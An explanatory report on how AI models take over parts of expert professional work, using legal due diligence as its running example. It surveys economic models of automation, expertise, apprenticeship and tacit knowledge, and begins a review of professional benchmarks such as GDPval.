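# AI and expert judgement in professional work: what models take over and where experts are still needed

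## What expert judgement is and how AI could displace it

Expert judgement in professional work means deciding what a piece of work should achieve and whether the result is good, when rules don't settle these questions. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can write, reason and operate software on request, now produce much of what lawyers, doctors, consultants, analysts, engineers and researchers used to produce alone. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied how this affects the expert's role, but they often mean different things by "judgement".

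### A company purchase, task by task

When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers read the target's contracts, licences, employment agreements and court files to find out what the buyer would be taking on. The seller puts these documents in an online data room, often in no useful order. Labour economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, or units of work, and this job has at least six: framing the question (such as whether the buyer wants the patents, the staff or the customers), gathering and sorting the documents, spotting problems such as an ordinary-looking clause that lets the largest customer leave if the company changes hands, deciding what risk is acceptable, drafting the report, and signing it.

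Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Room to Report*, describe LEXI, a system that researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS are developing with the law firm GÖRG. Its design splits the job like this:

| Task | The model's part | The lawyers' part |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | None | Choose the document categories, the questions and the layout of the report |
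| Gathering and sorting | Proposes one or more of 72 document types for each file | Confirm, change or reject the label |
| Spotting the unusual clause | Answers listed questions, with the supporting passage and page number | Check and correct each answer |
| Deciding what risk is acceptable | None; it may not alter a rating | Rate each risk and write recommendations |
| Drafting | Arranges the reviewed findings into a draft | Edit the draft and settle the wording |
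| Signing | None | Answer for the report |

The team tested the sorting on two real German deals, with 76 and 73 documents. GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning, ranked the right label first for 98% of the documents in one deal and 95% in the other. A human expert also compared 41 extracted answers with reference answers, and all 41 matched, though Hübers and colleagues call that sample too small for a robust estimate. Nobody has yet formally tested the drafting. It is also unclear whether the system would catch a very unusual clause, because the model answers questions that lawyers listed in advance, and a clause can be dangerous for a reason that nobody thought to list.

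### Exposure, use and kinds of knowledge

A model could do several of these tasks, so the lawyer's occupation has high AI exposure. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do an occupation's tasks or already does them, and researchers score it for each occupation. High exposure does not by itself mean job loss. Autor (2026), an economist at MIT, compares two cases in the lecture *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. Ride-hailing removed the expertise from driving for hire, but drivers stayed in work. In accounting, technology removed supporting tasks and the expertise remained. An occupation with a high exposure score could lose its expertise or keep it.

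Liability also limits the use of models for work they are technically able to do. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models rate 2,087 work activities for feasibility and for the damage a failure would cause. On the activities where the models disagreed most, a human panel's managers, lawyers and other risk specialists gave a mean risk of 2.86 out of 5, compared with the models' 2.51. The gap is modest, and rating an activity as risky is not the same as refusing to use a model for it. Still, the result fits the need for an expert to sign off the work, since clients cannot sue a model and bar associations cannot disbar one.

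How people use a model matters as much as what it can do. A lawyer who forwards the model's summary of a contract unread is using it to automate the task, while one who reads the contract and then asks the model for anything missing is using it to complement their own work. The distinction is less clear in practice. Autor's lecture describes a 2023 experiment in which Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. A third of those users said they had submitted the first output unedited. Another 53% reported editing it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. Noy and Zhang thought it unclear whether this pointed to people losing work to the tool or doing more with it.

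Tasks also differ in the knowledge they require. Codified knowledge has been written down in rules, textbooks or procedures, while tacit knowledge comes with practice, and its holder cannot fully write it down. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) gives the examples of a caseworker who has learned which clients need closer follow-up, a surgeon who can tell when a tissue's tension is wrong, and a negotiator who can sense the mood of a room. Much of contract review relies on codified knowledge. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of frontier models, describes a public collection of 510 commercial contracts in which lawyers marked 41 kinds of clause, so anyone can test a model with yes-or-no questions about them.

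Models may take over the tacit part of expert judgement as well as the codified part, because they learn from examples. The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, whose work Autor summarises, argue that this lets a model pick up patterns that nobody has reduced to rules. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, instead draw the boundary between work whose results people can measure and work whose results they cannot, however prestigious or complex the work.

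That boundary makes verification, which means checking that finished work is correct and fit for its purpose, a separate task. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) starts from the observation that models write contract clauses that look polished and complete, while the quality of a clause also depends on legal expertise and the jurisdiction. Some checks take little effort. For example, LEXI's software can confirm that a quoted passage occurs in the source document. But a lawyer has to judge whether the passage matters to this buyer, and lawyers have limited time.

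### Knowing what one wants, and knowing whether one has got it

Judgement covers two abilities, which are needed at opposite ends of the purchase. At the start, someone has to know what is wanted, including what the deal is for and which discoveries would end it. At the end, someone has to tell whether the report is any good. People often have one ability without the other. A founder who buys a rival for its patents may know exactly what the purchase is for but be unable to tell a sound licence from a defective one, while a lawyer may see the defect at once but not know whether this founder would mind.

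Catalini and colleagues expect firms to arrange work around this division as a "sandwich", in which people set the intent, machines execute and people verify. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, likewise treat software tools as substitutes for skill in doing the work. They single out "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve something, which is part of knowing what one wants. How long the division will last is disputed, and Catalini and colleagues also argue that agents which plan and learn by themselves are increasingly taking over the judgement that people keep in such theories.

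At the end of 2026 the strongest models work as agents, which plan a job, use software and carry on without a person at each step, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and helped solve long-standing open problems. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, though probably unable to automate AI research fully. Results are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR's researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added such tasks to their suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue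 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing an evaluation requires a sense of what is worth finding out, and scoring an argument requires an eye for quality, so the models fell short on both kinds of judgement, though each was tested with only one task. Models also fell short in office work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the regular work of the research organisation Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the leading models averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tried six models, including the two strongest, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

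### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts also make mistakes, and psychologists know a fair amount about when. Daniel Kahneman documented errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition served them well. They set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. Intuition therefore deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

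Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections in infants before blood tests were positive, but at first could not describe how. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular cases with them. Several of the cues were new to the medical literature, and they later went into a training programme, so tacit knowledge can be codified if someone works to draw it out. People who pick individual stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not meet the first condition. In a long-running study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts made no better long-range political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but was infecting them himself by examining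 their tongues without washing his hands in between.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right, because correct and faulty intuitions feel the same to the expert. Experts can also be skilled at some of their profession's tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and give the example of auditors, who may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Contract lawyers are probably similar. They can check immediately whether an agreement names German law, but when they rate a clause as low risk, it may take years for a dispute to test the rating, and most clauses are never disputed.

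Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, are more hopeful and suggest that important tasks in legal reasoning, diagnosis and financial risk assessment may meet the conditions. But their own figures leave some doubt about using experts as the benchmark. Specialists rated AI answers about the news using written standards that the team had refined for consistency. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the specialists scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on the quality of sources and 0.72 on neutrality. These scores also don't show whether the specialists were right, since experts can agree and still be wrong.

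Replacing an expert's judgement does not always make the result worse, because simple formulas sometimes do better than experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein attribute the rules' advantage to their consistency when cues are very weak, and to people's lapses of attention when the environment is highly predictable.

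### Three meanings of displacement

If a law firm adopts a system like LEXI for all its purchases, the system could displace the firm's experts in three ways, which need not happen together.

A model may take over lawyers' tasks, starting with sorting, then extraction, then much of the drafting, so that a law firm needs fewer hours of their time per deal. Whether the firm then employs fewer lawyers depends on how many more deals it takes on at the lower price and how much checking the extra output needs.

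The lawyers may instead formally make every decision but in practice follow the model. LEXI has a review gate after sorting and another after extraction, but these catch errors only if the reviewer checks carefully. People tend to become more passive and less vigilant when a machine is in charge. Psychologists call it automation bias when someone accepts a machine's suggestion although their own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it, and experiments have measured how often this happens. Nobody loses a job in this scenario. If the model is right more often than the lawyer, the reports may even improve on average, but errors that an attentive lawyer would have caught will get through.

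AI could also lead to fewer people becoming experts. Sorting a data room is dull, but it is one way for trainee lawyers to learn what a normal contract looks like, and so to recognise an abnormal one. Autor asks whether people can gain judgement without the grunt work and calls the problem "the experience Catch-22". Catalini and colleagues call it the "Missing Junior Loop", because firms that automate entry-level work also stop training the people who could later check the machines' work. But they also think simulated practice with AI could help people become experts faster, so AI may not reduce the number of experts overall. A firm could well hire more senior lawyers to check models' work in the same year that it takes on fewer trainees.

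### What each kind of evidence can show

The conclusions of an economic model are only as good as its assumptions. In the model of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, cheap machine knowledge always lowers the wage gain from an extra year of schooling. It raises the value of practice only if codified and practical knowledge complement each other, which the model assumes.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, can establish that a model is able to do something. This helps show whether it could take over a task, but offers little evidence about whether a firm would let it. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why high scores also overstate what a model can do at work. Test designers often calibrate tests against earlier models rather than people, test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests.

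Controlled trials are the evidence to look for on whether experts who formally make a decision are following the machine. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, or plant a wrong suggestion and count how many people accept it, so they can attribute the difference to the model. But these trials test narrow tasks and often use old systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest synthesis of experiments on people working with AI mostly pools studies from before the current generation of language models.

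Records of use, such as logs of what people ask a model to do, cover far more real work than any trial can. Researchers can use them to distinguish requests to write a clause from requests to criticise one. But the logs don't show what happens after the session ends, including how much of the output, if any, the lawyer checks.

Employment data are the closest we have to a test of whether fewer people are entering a profession, but they are also the hardest evidence to interpret. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites payroll records on 22 to 25 year olds, a common stand-in for junior workers. Their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. The paper also cites the European Central Bank, which attributes weak employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD, which finds that language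 models' role in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". A shrinking intake of trainees would produce such a shortfall, but so would a hiring slump that happened to hit the same occupations hardest.

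## Economic models of automation, expertise and training

Employment figures alone rarely show why firms hire fewer juniors, so economists also build models. They make a few assumptions about how firms and workers behave, then calculate how AI would affect pay, hiring and training under those assumptions. The main models differ in whether they assume AI replaces effort within a task, whole tasks within an occupation, or the routine work that juniors do in exchange for training.

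### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

A doctor predicts which disease a patient has and then decides what to do about it. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) use "judgement" only for the second step, which takes effort because the decision-maker must work out what each possible outcome would be worth. They conclude that prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, as long as the judgement is not too difficult. When there are very many possible situations, the effect of better prediction on judgement depends largely on whether it lets a machine make the decision by itself.

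In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, which appeared six years later, Agrawal and colleagues split judgement into opportunity judgement and payoff judgement. They model a person who improves a piece of work round by round. Opportunity judgement is the probability that the person notices a further improvement in each round, and the work ends the first time they notice none. The person then puts effort into making the improvement, and the chance of success rises with their effort and implementation skill. Payoff judgement is the ability to know which action fits the situation or whether a draft does its job. Without it, even a successful change brings the person nothing. A tool such as AI raises the chance of success, lowers the cost of effort, or both. It also makes the person's own extra effort count for less.

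People therefore put in less effort with the tool and still gain more from each improvement. How much more they gain overall depends on their abilities. If a person notices the next improvement with probability γ in every round, makes a net gain of M from each one and does not discount the future, the whole process is worth γM/(1 − γ) on average. In an invented example, two consultants, Anna and Ben, each revise a report for a client. Anna notices a further improvement half of the time and Ben 80% of the time, so on average Anna makes one improvement and Ben makes four. If AI raises the net gain from each improvement from €100 to €150, Anna's revisions become worth €50 more and Ben's €200 more. Opportunity judgement always gains value in this way, because someone who finds more to improve uses the tool more often.

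Payoff judgement gains value only if the work gets more accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the right treatment does a patient 100 units of good, the wrong one does 50 units of harm, and AI raises the accuracy of diagnosis from 70% to 90%. The average benefit per treated patient rises from 55 to 85. A doctor who knows what to do about 90% of diagnoses gains 27 units per patient, and one who knows what to do about 30% gains 9. But AI also gives doctors a reason to put in less effort. If both doctors relied on it so heavily that accuracy fell to 65%, the more knowledgeable one would lose about 7 units per patient and the other about 2. Both might still use the tool because it saves them work, but it would be worth less to the more knowledgeable doctor than to the other. Agrawal and colleagues prove that accuracy rises in their simplest medical example, but they cannot prove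 it in general. The effect resembles automation bias, except that these doctors relax deliberately to save effort.

Implementation skill, which here includes skill at diagnosis, loses value. In the equations that Agrawal and colleagues use to study pay, a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost from the tool. They cite one experiment that comes close to separating implementation from judgement. Roldán-Monés (2024) gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool helped weaker debaters argue more clearly and helped stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues read clarity as implementation and the other qualities as judgement, which is plausible, but Roldán-Monés did not set out to measure either.

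Tools of modest quality should narrow pay gaps because they most help people with the least implementation skill. Better tools should widen the gaps again because they multiply differences in opportunity judgement. This U-shape occurs only if differences in implementation skill are large relative to differences in opportunity judgement. If people differ only in judgement, pay gaps widen from the start.

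Agrawal and colleagues also expect full automation to become less likely as tools improve, because it requires someone to specify the judgement in advance, and better tools make judgement more valuable. This prediction depends on the tool leaving judgement to people. In their basic example, the worker's chance of noticing an improvement is the same with and without the tool, although they accept that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement. If AI noticed improvements as well as Ben does, Anna could make four too, and Ben's advantage would disappear. METR's experience with evaluations designed by AI suggests that people like Ben still have an advantage in some kinds of work.

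### Which tasks go, and who can do the rest

Agrawal and colleagues follow one person on one piece of work. Across a whole occupation, such as law, the effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks it removes. *Expertise*, a 2025 journal article by Autor and Thompson, first compares two office jobs. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and computed prices. Computers could do these routine tasks in both jobs, so a simple exposure score would suggest the same outcome for both. But accounting clerks still had to solve problems that required specialised knowledge, while inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing.

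Autor and Thompson assume that a worker with a given level of expertise can do every task that requires that level or less, and none that requires more. They also assume that the tasks of an occupation are bundled, so each worker must do all the tasks that machines don't. Professionals file their own travel receipts, for example, because only they know why they spent the money. Anyone who can't do the hardest remaining task therefore can't enter the occupation, however good they are at the rest.

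In an invented example, an occupation has four tasks that require expertise of 2, 3, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a workforce of 1,000 people is spread evenly along the scale. Only the 200 people at 8 or above can do the job. If software takes over the two hard tasks, the hardest one left is a 3, and 700 people qualify. They compete for the work and pay falls. If software takes over the two easy tasks instead, the 200 qualified people spend all day on the hard ones. Each produces more, and their pay rises.

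To test this on real occupations, Autor and Thompson use the average expertise of all the tasks in an occupation, not the expertise its hardest task requires. In the example, the average starts at 5, rises to 7.5 if the easy tasks are removed and falls to 2.5 if the hard ones are. They expect a rising average to shrink the pool of qualified people, raising pay and reducing employment compared with other occupations. The average doesn't match the entry rule exactly, because removing easy tasks leaves the hardest task unchanged. Under the strict rule, all 200 people stay qualified, and the occupation shrinks only in comparison with others that have become easier to enter.

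They then measured expertise by vocabulary, so that the measure didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a job. They counted a task as expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a recognisable field, such as plumbing or ornithology. Next they compared the tasks listed in two official US descriptions of occupations, from 1977 and 2018. The wording differed almost everywhere, so they converted each task description into numbers that represent its meaning and measured the distances between them. This let them sort each occupation's tasks into those that had disappeared, those that had stayed and those that were new. Finally, they compared the results with pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

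The two groups of clerks moved in opposite directions:

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Average hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | Average hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

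The accounting group lost 31% of its workers while its pay rose by 39%, and the inventory group almost tripled in size while its pay fell by 13%. Two occupations are weak evidence, and the growth of warehousing probably helped to raise the number of inventory clerks, but Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across the occupations they studied. Relative pay fell in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, and employment fell in occupations where average expertise rose.

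The number of tasks has a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks gained both pay and workers, as one would expect if demand for their work had grown. Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if all the routine tasks it had in 1977 vanished. This calculation predicted the changes in expertise, pay and employment over the next four decades. It also helps explain why computers reduced employment in routine jobs without consistently reducing their pay.

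The data end in 2018, before large language models were in wide use, so they show what happened when software took over work that programmers could write down as rules. Autor and Thompson model automation as moving from less expert to more expert tasks, though they say the framework allows any order. AI may well follow a different order, since it can do some demanding tasks before some simple ones. For lawyers who review a company purchase, the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it takes over sorting documents, the remaining work demands more expertise and the lawyers who can do it should earn more. If it also judges which clauses are dangerous, the work becomes easier to enter.

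If AI removes only the easy tasks, a trainee who can do little besides sorting no longer qualifies for the job. Firms may respond by giving trainees harder work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports a study that described entry-level work to managers as either standardised or requiring professional judgement and independent problem-solving. When the work was complex, managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a junior was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale. This is a moderate difference in what managers say they would do, and it does not show how newcomers would learn to do the complex work.

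### How juniors pay for their training

In Autor and Thompson's model, people have more or less expertise, but nobody learns. In practice, the supply of experts depends on someone paying to train them. Gary Becker pointed out that firms spend too little on general skills, which other employers can also use, because a rival can hire the worker after the training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes how professional firms got round this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, and so recover the cost of the training before the associate left.

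Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, model this bargain between an expert and a novice who has no cash and can pay only with what they produce. The novice may leave at any time with the knowledge gained so far, and stays only to learn more. Promising to pay later doesn't work. An article on the research in Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Rayo's business school, gives the example of a cook who learns everything from a master chef, opens a restaurant and never pays the chef back. The expert therefore teaches slowly, and a novice who could have learned everything in a year or two may take ten.

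A simplified example with invented figures shows how the number e, about 2.72, comes from the terms of this bargain. Suppose that both sides discount the future by 10% a year, that the novice hands over everything they produce during training, and that a fully trained person produces €300,000 a year. The novice could leave at any moment and earn the value of what they can already produce. To keep them for another year without pay, the expert has to teach them enough to raise that value by about 10%. Teaching them more would end the training sooner than necessary, so the novice's output grows by 10% a year until they know everything.

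The expert also decides how long the training lasts. The novice's output grows at the same rate at which the expert discounts the future, so every year of training is worth the same to the expert today, and the total gain is the novice's starting output multiplied by the number of years. A longer training has more years but must start from a lower output, because output grows at the same rate to the same final level. With a discount rate of 10%, adding a year to a training of T years increases the number of years by a fraction 1/T and reduces the starting output by about 10%, so the best length is ten years. Over those ten years, output grows by a factor of e. With a discount rate of 5%, the best length is twenty years, and output grows by the same factor. The expert therefore does best to give the novice enough knowledge at once to produce 1/e of a graduate's output, or about €110,000 a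 year here, and to exchange the rest of the knowledge for work.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to a bargain in which a novice exchanges work for training. AI does simple work at almost no cost, so a novice who can't outperform it has nothing to offer in exchange. They define the expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), the novice's best starting point already lies beyond what AI can do, so the firm can offer training of the same length as before and earn at least as much from it. If the ratio is below e, the firm has to give away more knowledge at the outset to get the novice past the AI. This leaves the firm with less knowledge to exchange for work, so training gets shorter.

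In the invented example, with all amounts in thousands of euros, the results are as follows:

| Graduate's yearly output | Yearly output of a novice who just outperforms AI | Ratio | Length of training | What the novice's work is worth to the firm at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 3 | 10 years | 1,104 |
| 300 | 150 | 2 | 6.9 years | 1,040 |
| 300 | 250 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | 456 |
| 450 | 150 | 3 | 10 years | 1,655 |

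When the graduate produces 300 and AI produces 100, training is sure to be at least as profitable as it was without AI. When AI produces 150, this is no longer guaranteed, but the firm loses only 6% of its gain from training. The loss becomes serious when AI's output gets close to the graduate's. If AI produces 250, a firm that spends more than €456,000 on recruiting and supervising a trainee would do better not to take one on. So firms can no longer count on training being as profitable as before once the ratio of the graduate's output to AI's falls below e (about 2.72), but the collapse that Garicano and Rayo warn of may come only at a much lower ratio. In the bottom row, AI also raises the graduate's output by half, which brings the ratio back to 3 and makes training more profitable than it was without AI.

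In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between a floor and a ceiling. AI raises the floor by doing the paperwork that junior associates used to do, and it raises the ceiling by letting well-trained associates and partners do more and bill more. The article compares the graduate's output with what AI produces alone, as an earlier version of Garicano and Rayo's paper did. Suppose that AI alone produces 100, a novice who has just become better than AI produces 150 with its help, and a graduate produces 300. The graduate produces 3 times as much as AI alone but only 2 times as much as the novice with AI, which is the newer comparison. A firm that relied on the older definition would therefore wrongly consider its training safe.

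### How automation could slow the passing on of tacit knowledge

Garicano and Rayo examine one bargain between an expert and a novice. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, considers what happens to an economy when many such bargains disappear. In this model, people are novices for the first half of their career and experts for the second. Production needs an expert's knowledge and some routine work, which either novices or machines can do. Novices who do the routine work meet experts at random and learn by watching them. They also each have an idea of their own. When they become experts, their skill equals that of the best expert they met or the quality of their own idea, whichever is higher.

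An invented example shows why it matters how many experts a novice works with. Suppose ten experts have skills from 1 to 10, and a novice has no good ideas of their own. If the novice works with three experts at random, the best of the three has an average skill of 8.25. If machines take over two thirds of the routine work and the novice works with only one expert, the average is 5.5. The next generation of experts is then less skilled, and the novices who learn from them start from a lower level.

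Firms automate more than is good for society in this model. Today's experts get the savings from automation, while much of the cost falls on people who will work decades later. If automation is moderate, some learning continues and growth is slower but positive. If it is extensive, tacit knowledge wears away and the economy stagnates. Ide estimates the loss with a formula for the reduction in annual growth, in percentage points:

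100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is the growth rate before AI, a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI automates, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, θ describes how much experts differ in skill, and T is the number of years people spend in each half of their career. Ide sets g at 2%, x at 65%, θ at 0.5 and T at 20. If AI automates 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points, and if it automates 30%, by about 0.35 points. Ide combines these losses with other economists' forecasts of the one-time productivity gain from AI. In the milder case, the losses cancel a gain of 0.71% within 15 years. In the more severe case, they cancel a gain of 7% within 20 years, and by 2100 output is about 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

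Ide presents these calculations as illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that AI only automates entry-level work and never helps anyone invent anything. They are also sensitive to x, which Ide takes from research on international trade and the spread of knowledge. Lowering x from 65% to 30% shrinks the larger loss from 0.35 to about 0.07 points a year. Some routine work may also teach nothing, in which case automating it does not harm learning.

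Ide's result depends on a failure in the market for training, because novices have no wealth to pay for it. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, show that automation can lower output even if workers can borrow freely and no market fails. Suppose that AI lowers junior pay in a profession from €40,000 to €36,000 a year and raises senior pay from €60,000 to €64,000 (invented figures). The sum is unchanged, but the money comes later. If a young person values a euro in the second half of a career at two thirds of a euro now, the combined value drops from €80,000 to about €78,700. Some people will choose work that pays better at the start, and the profession will later have fewer experienced members.

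This happens when automation saves firms only a little money. Large savings outweigh the effect and raise output. Asriyan and colleagues tested their mechanism on industrial robots in the United States. In industries where robots took over mainly junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce grew older, and pay rose more steeply with age. They estimate that robots raised total output, but that people leaving the labour force offset almost all of the growth in GDP. Factory robots are only loosely comparable to AI in law firms, though the link between junior work and later skill is similar.

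Ide therefore disagrees with Asriyan and colleagues about policy. Ide suggests subsidizing mentoring or taxing entry-level automation, which could leave society better off because firms automate too much. Asriyan and colleagues find that any measure to prevent the fall in output would hurt some people, including workers who are already senior when AI arrives. Those workers get the higher senior pay without having accepted the lower junior pay.

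### Objections and replies

In Autor and Thompson's model, rising expertise reduces an occupation's relative employment even when demand grows strongly, though cheaper work may still lead law firms to need more people of every kind. The model assumes that when the price of an occupation's work falls, the amount people buy rises by a larger percentage. Autor and Thompson accept that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because nobody wanted more bookkeeping. In Garicano and Rayo's bargain, growing demand helps juniors if it raises what a trained graduate can earn, but demand for routine work doesn't help them because AI can meet it.

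Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, expect juniors to return even if demand stays the same. In their model, each firm has a fixed number of tasks, juniors learn on the job, and firms need juniors to replace seniors who leave. As an example with invented figures, a firm has 100 seniors, 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave each year, and 10% of juniors learn enough each year to become seniors. The firm loses 10 seniors a year, and every 100 juniors yield 8 new seniors, since a fifth of those who have learned enough also leave. It therefore needs 125 juniors to keep 100 seniors.

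Productivity doesn't enter this calculation. If AI makes everyone more productive, the firm needs fewer people and may stop hiring juniors for a while. Later it runs short of seniors and hires a large new group. Friebel and colleagues call the juniors who looked for work during the freeze a "lost cohort". Those who come after them benefit from the shortage.

AI may also teach juniors, and Friebel and colleagues find that this changes the firm permanently. If juniors learn twice as fast, the firm in the example needs only about 63 of them to replace its seniors. A lower share of juniors would then reflect better training, and the number of experts need not fall. Ide is more cautious. An AI system can make up for part of the lost training by giving experts access to skills they never learned, but it also makes novices less willing to do hands-on work, since they can rely on the system later.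 A good AI tutor would also weaken the bargain that Garicano and Rayo describe, in which the expert can ask for years of low-paid work only because the novice can't get the knowledge elsewhere.

Firms could also pay for training directly, as some already do. Becker's poaching problem then returns in full, because the firm no longer recovers its costs from the junior's work. Garicano suggests that competitors could share the cost through industry-wide consortia, or that governments could pay part of it, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90% of wage costs during certified training. Rayo mentions contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for a long period after they qualify. Like the cook's promise to the chef, these contracts work only if someone can make the trained person stay or pay.

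Rayo prefers a third way of sharing the cost, in which universities teach students enough to be more useful than AI on their first day at work. In the simplified bargain above, this helps only by saving the firm the cost of bringing novices up to AI's level, because it doesn't give the firm any more knowledge to exchange for work. But partners' time is expensive, so the saving could be considerable.

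### What data could refute

Each of these models makes a prediction that evidence could contradict:

| Model | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | AI adds more value for people who are good at noticing what to improve | People with poor opportunity judgement gain as much from AI as those with good judgement |
| Autor and Thompson | Occupations that lose their easy tasks pay more and employ fewer people, compared with other occupations | Such occupations pay less and employ more |
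| Garicano and Rayo | Training keeps its length where graduates far outperform a novice who just beats AI, and gets shorter where they don't | Training shortens just as much where the ratio is well above e |
| Ide | People who had less contact with experts early in their career become less skilled experts | They do as well in mid-career as earlier generations did, even without AI's help |
| Asriyan and colleagues | When AI shifts pay towards the later years of a career and saves firms little, fewer people enter it | As many people enter as before |
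| Friebel and colleagues | Junior hiring recovers after a freeze, unless juniors now learn faster | Junior hiring stays low for many years although juniors learn no faster |

Some of these tests will take a long time, because nobody can compare the mid-career skills of people who began work in 2025 until the 2040s. By then, AI may have changed what skill means in their profession. The expertise leverage ratio is also hard to measure, since few firms record what a trainee or a graduate produces in a form that can be compared with AI output.

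The fall in junior hiring in the most exposed occupations also can't show which model is right, because several of them allow for it. Pay and the length of training are more informative. If AI has reduced hiring by removing easy tasks, as in Autor and Thompson's model, pay should rise for the workers who remain. If the bargain over training is breaking down, the time to qualification should shorten before trainee positions disappear. If firms have only paused hiring, they should later compete for the small number of people with a few years' experience, whose pay should jump.

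## Benchmarks that compare models' work with professionals' work

When firms' own records don't allow a comparison between people's output and AI's, benchmarks can provide part of that comparison. In the most informative benchmarks, a professional and a model do the same task, and other professionals in the field compare the results without knowing which one the model produced.

### How OpenAI built and graded GDPval

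The best-known benchmark of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected its 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they picked the occupations that have the highest total earnings and are done mainly at a computer. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, journalists, software developers and industrial engineers, and workers in all 44 together earn about $3 trillion a year.

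Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few of them. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. That choice is sensible for tracking the strongest models, but GDPval's broad selection is more useful for studying whether experts in ordinary professions are losing their work to AI.

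Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the GDPval tasks on work from their own occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. At least three reviewers checked every task, including one from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could do it with the material supplied. This check makes the comparison fair but also makes GDPval easier than ordinary work, in which someone usually has to find out what is missing.

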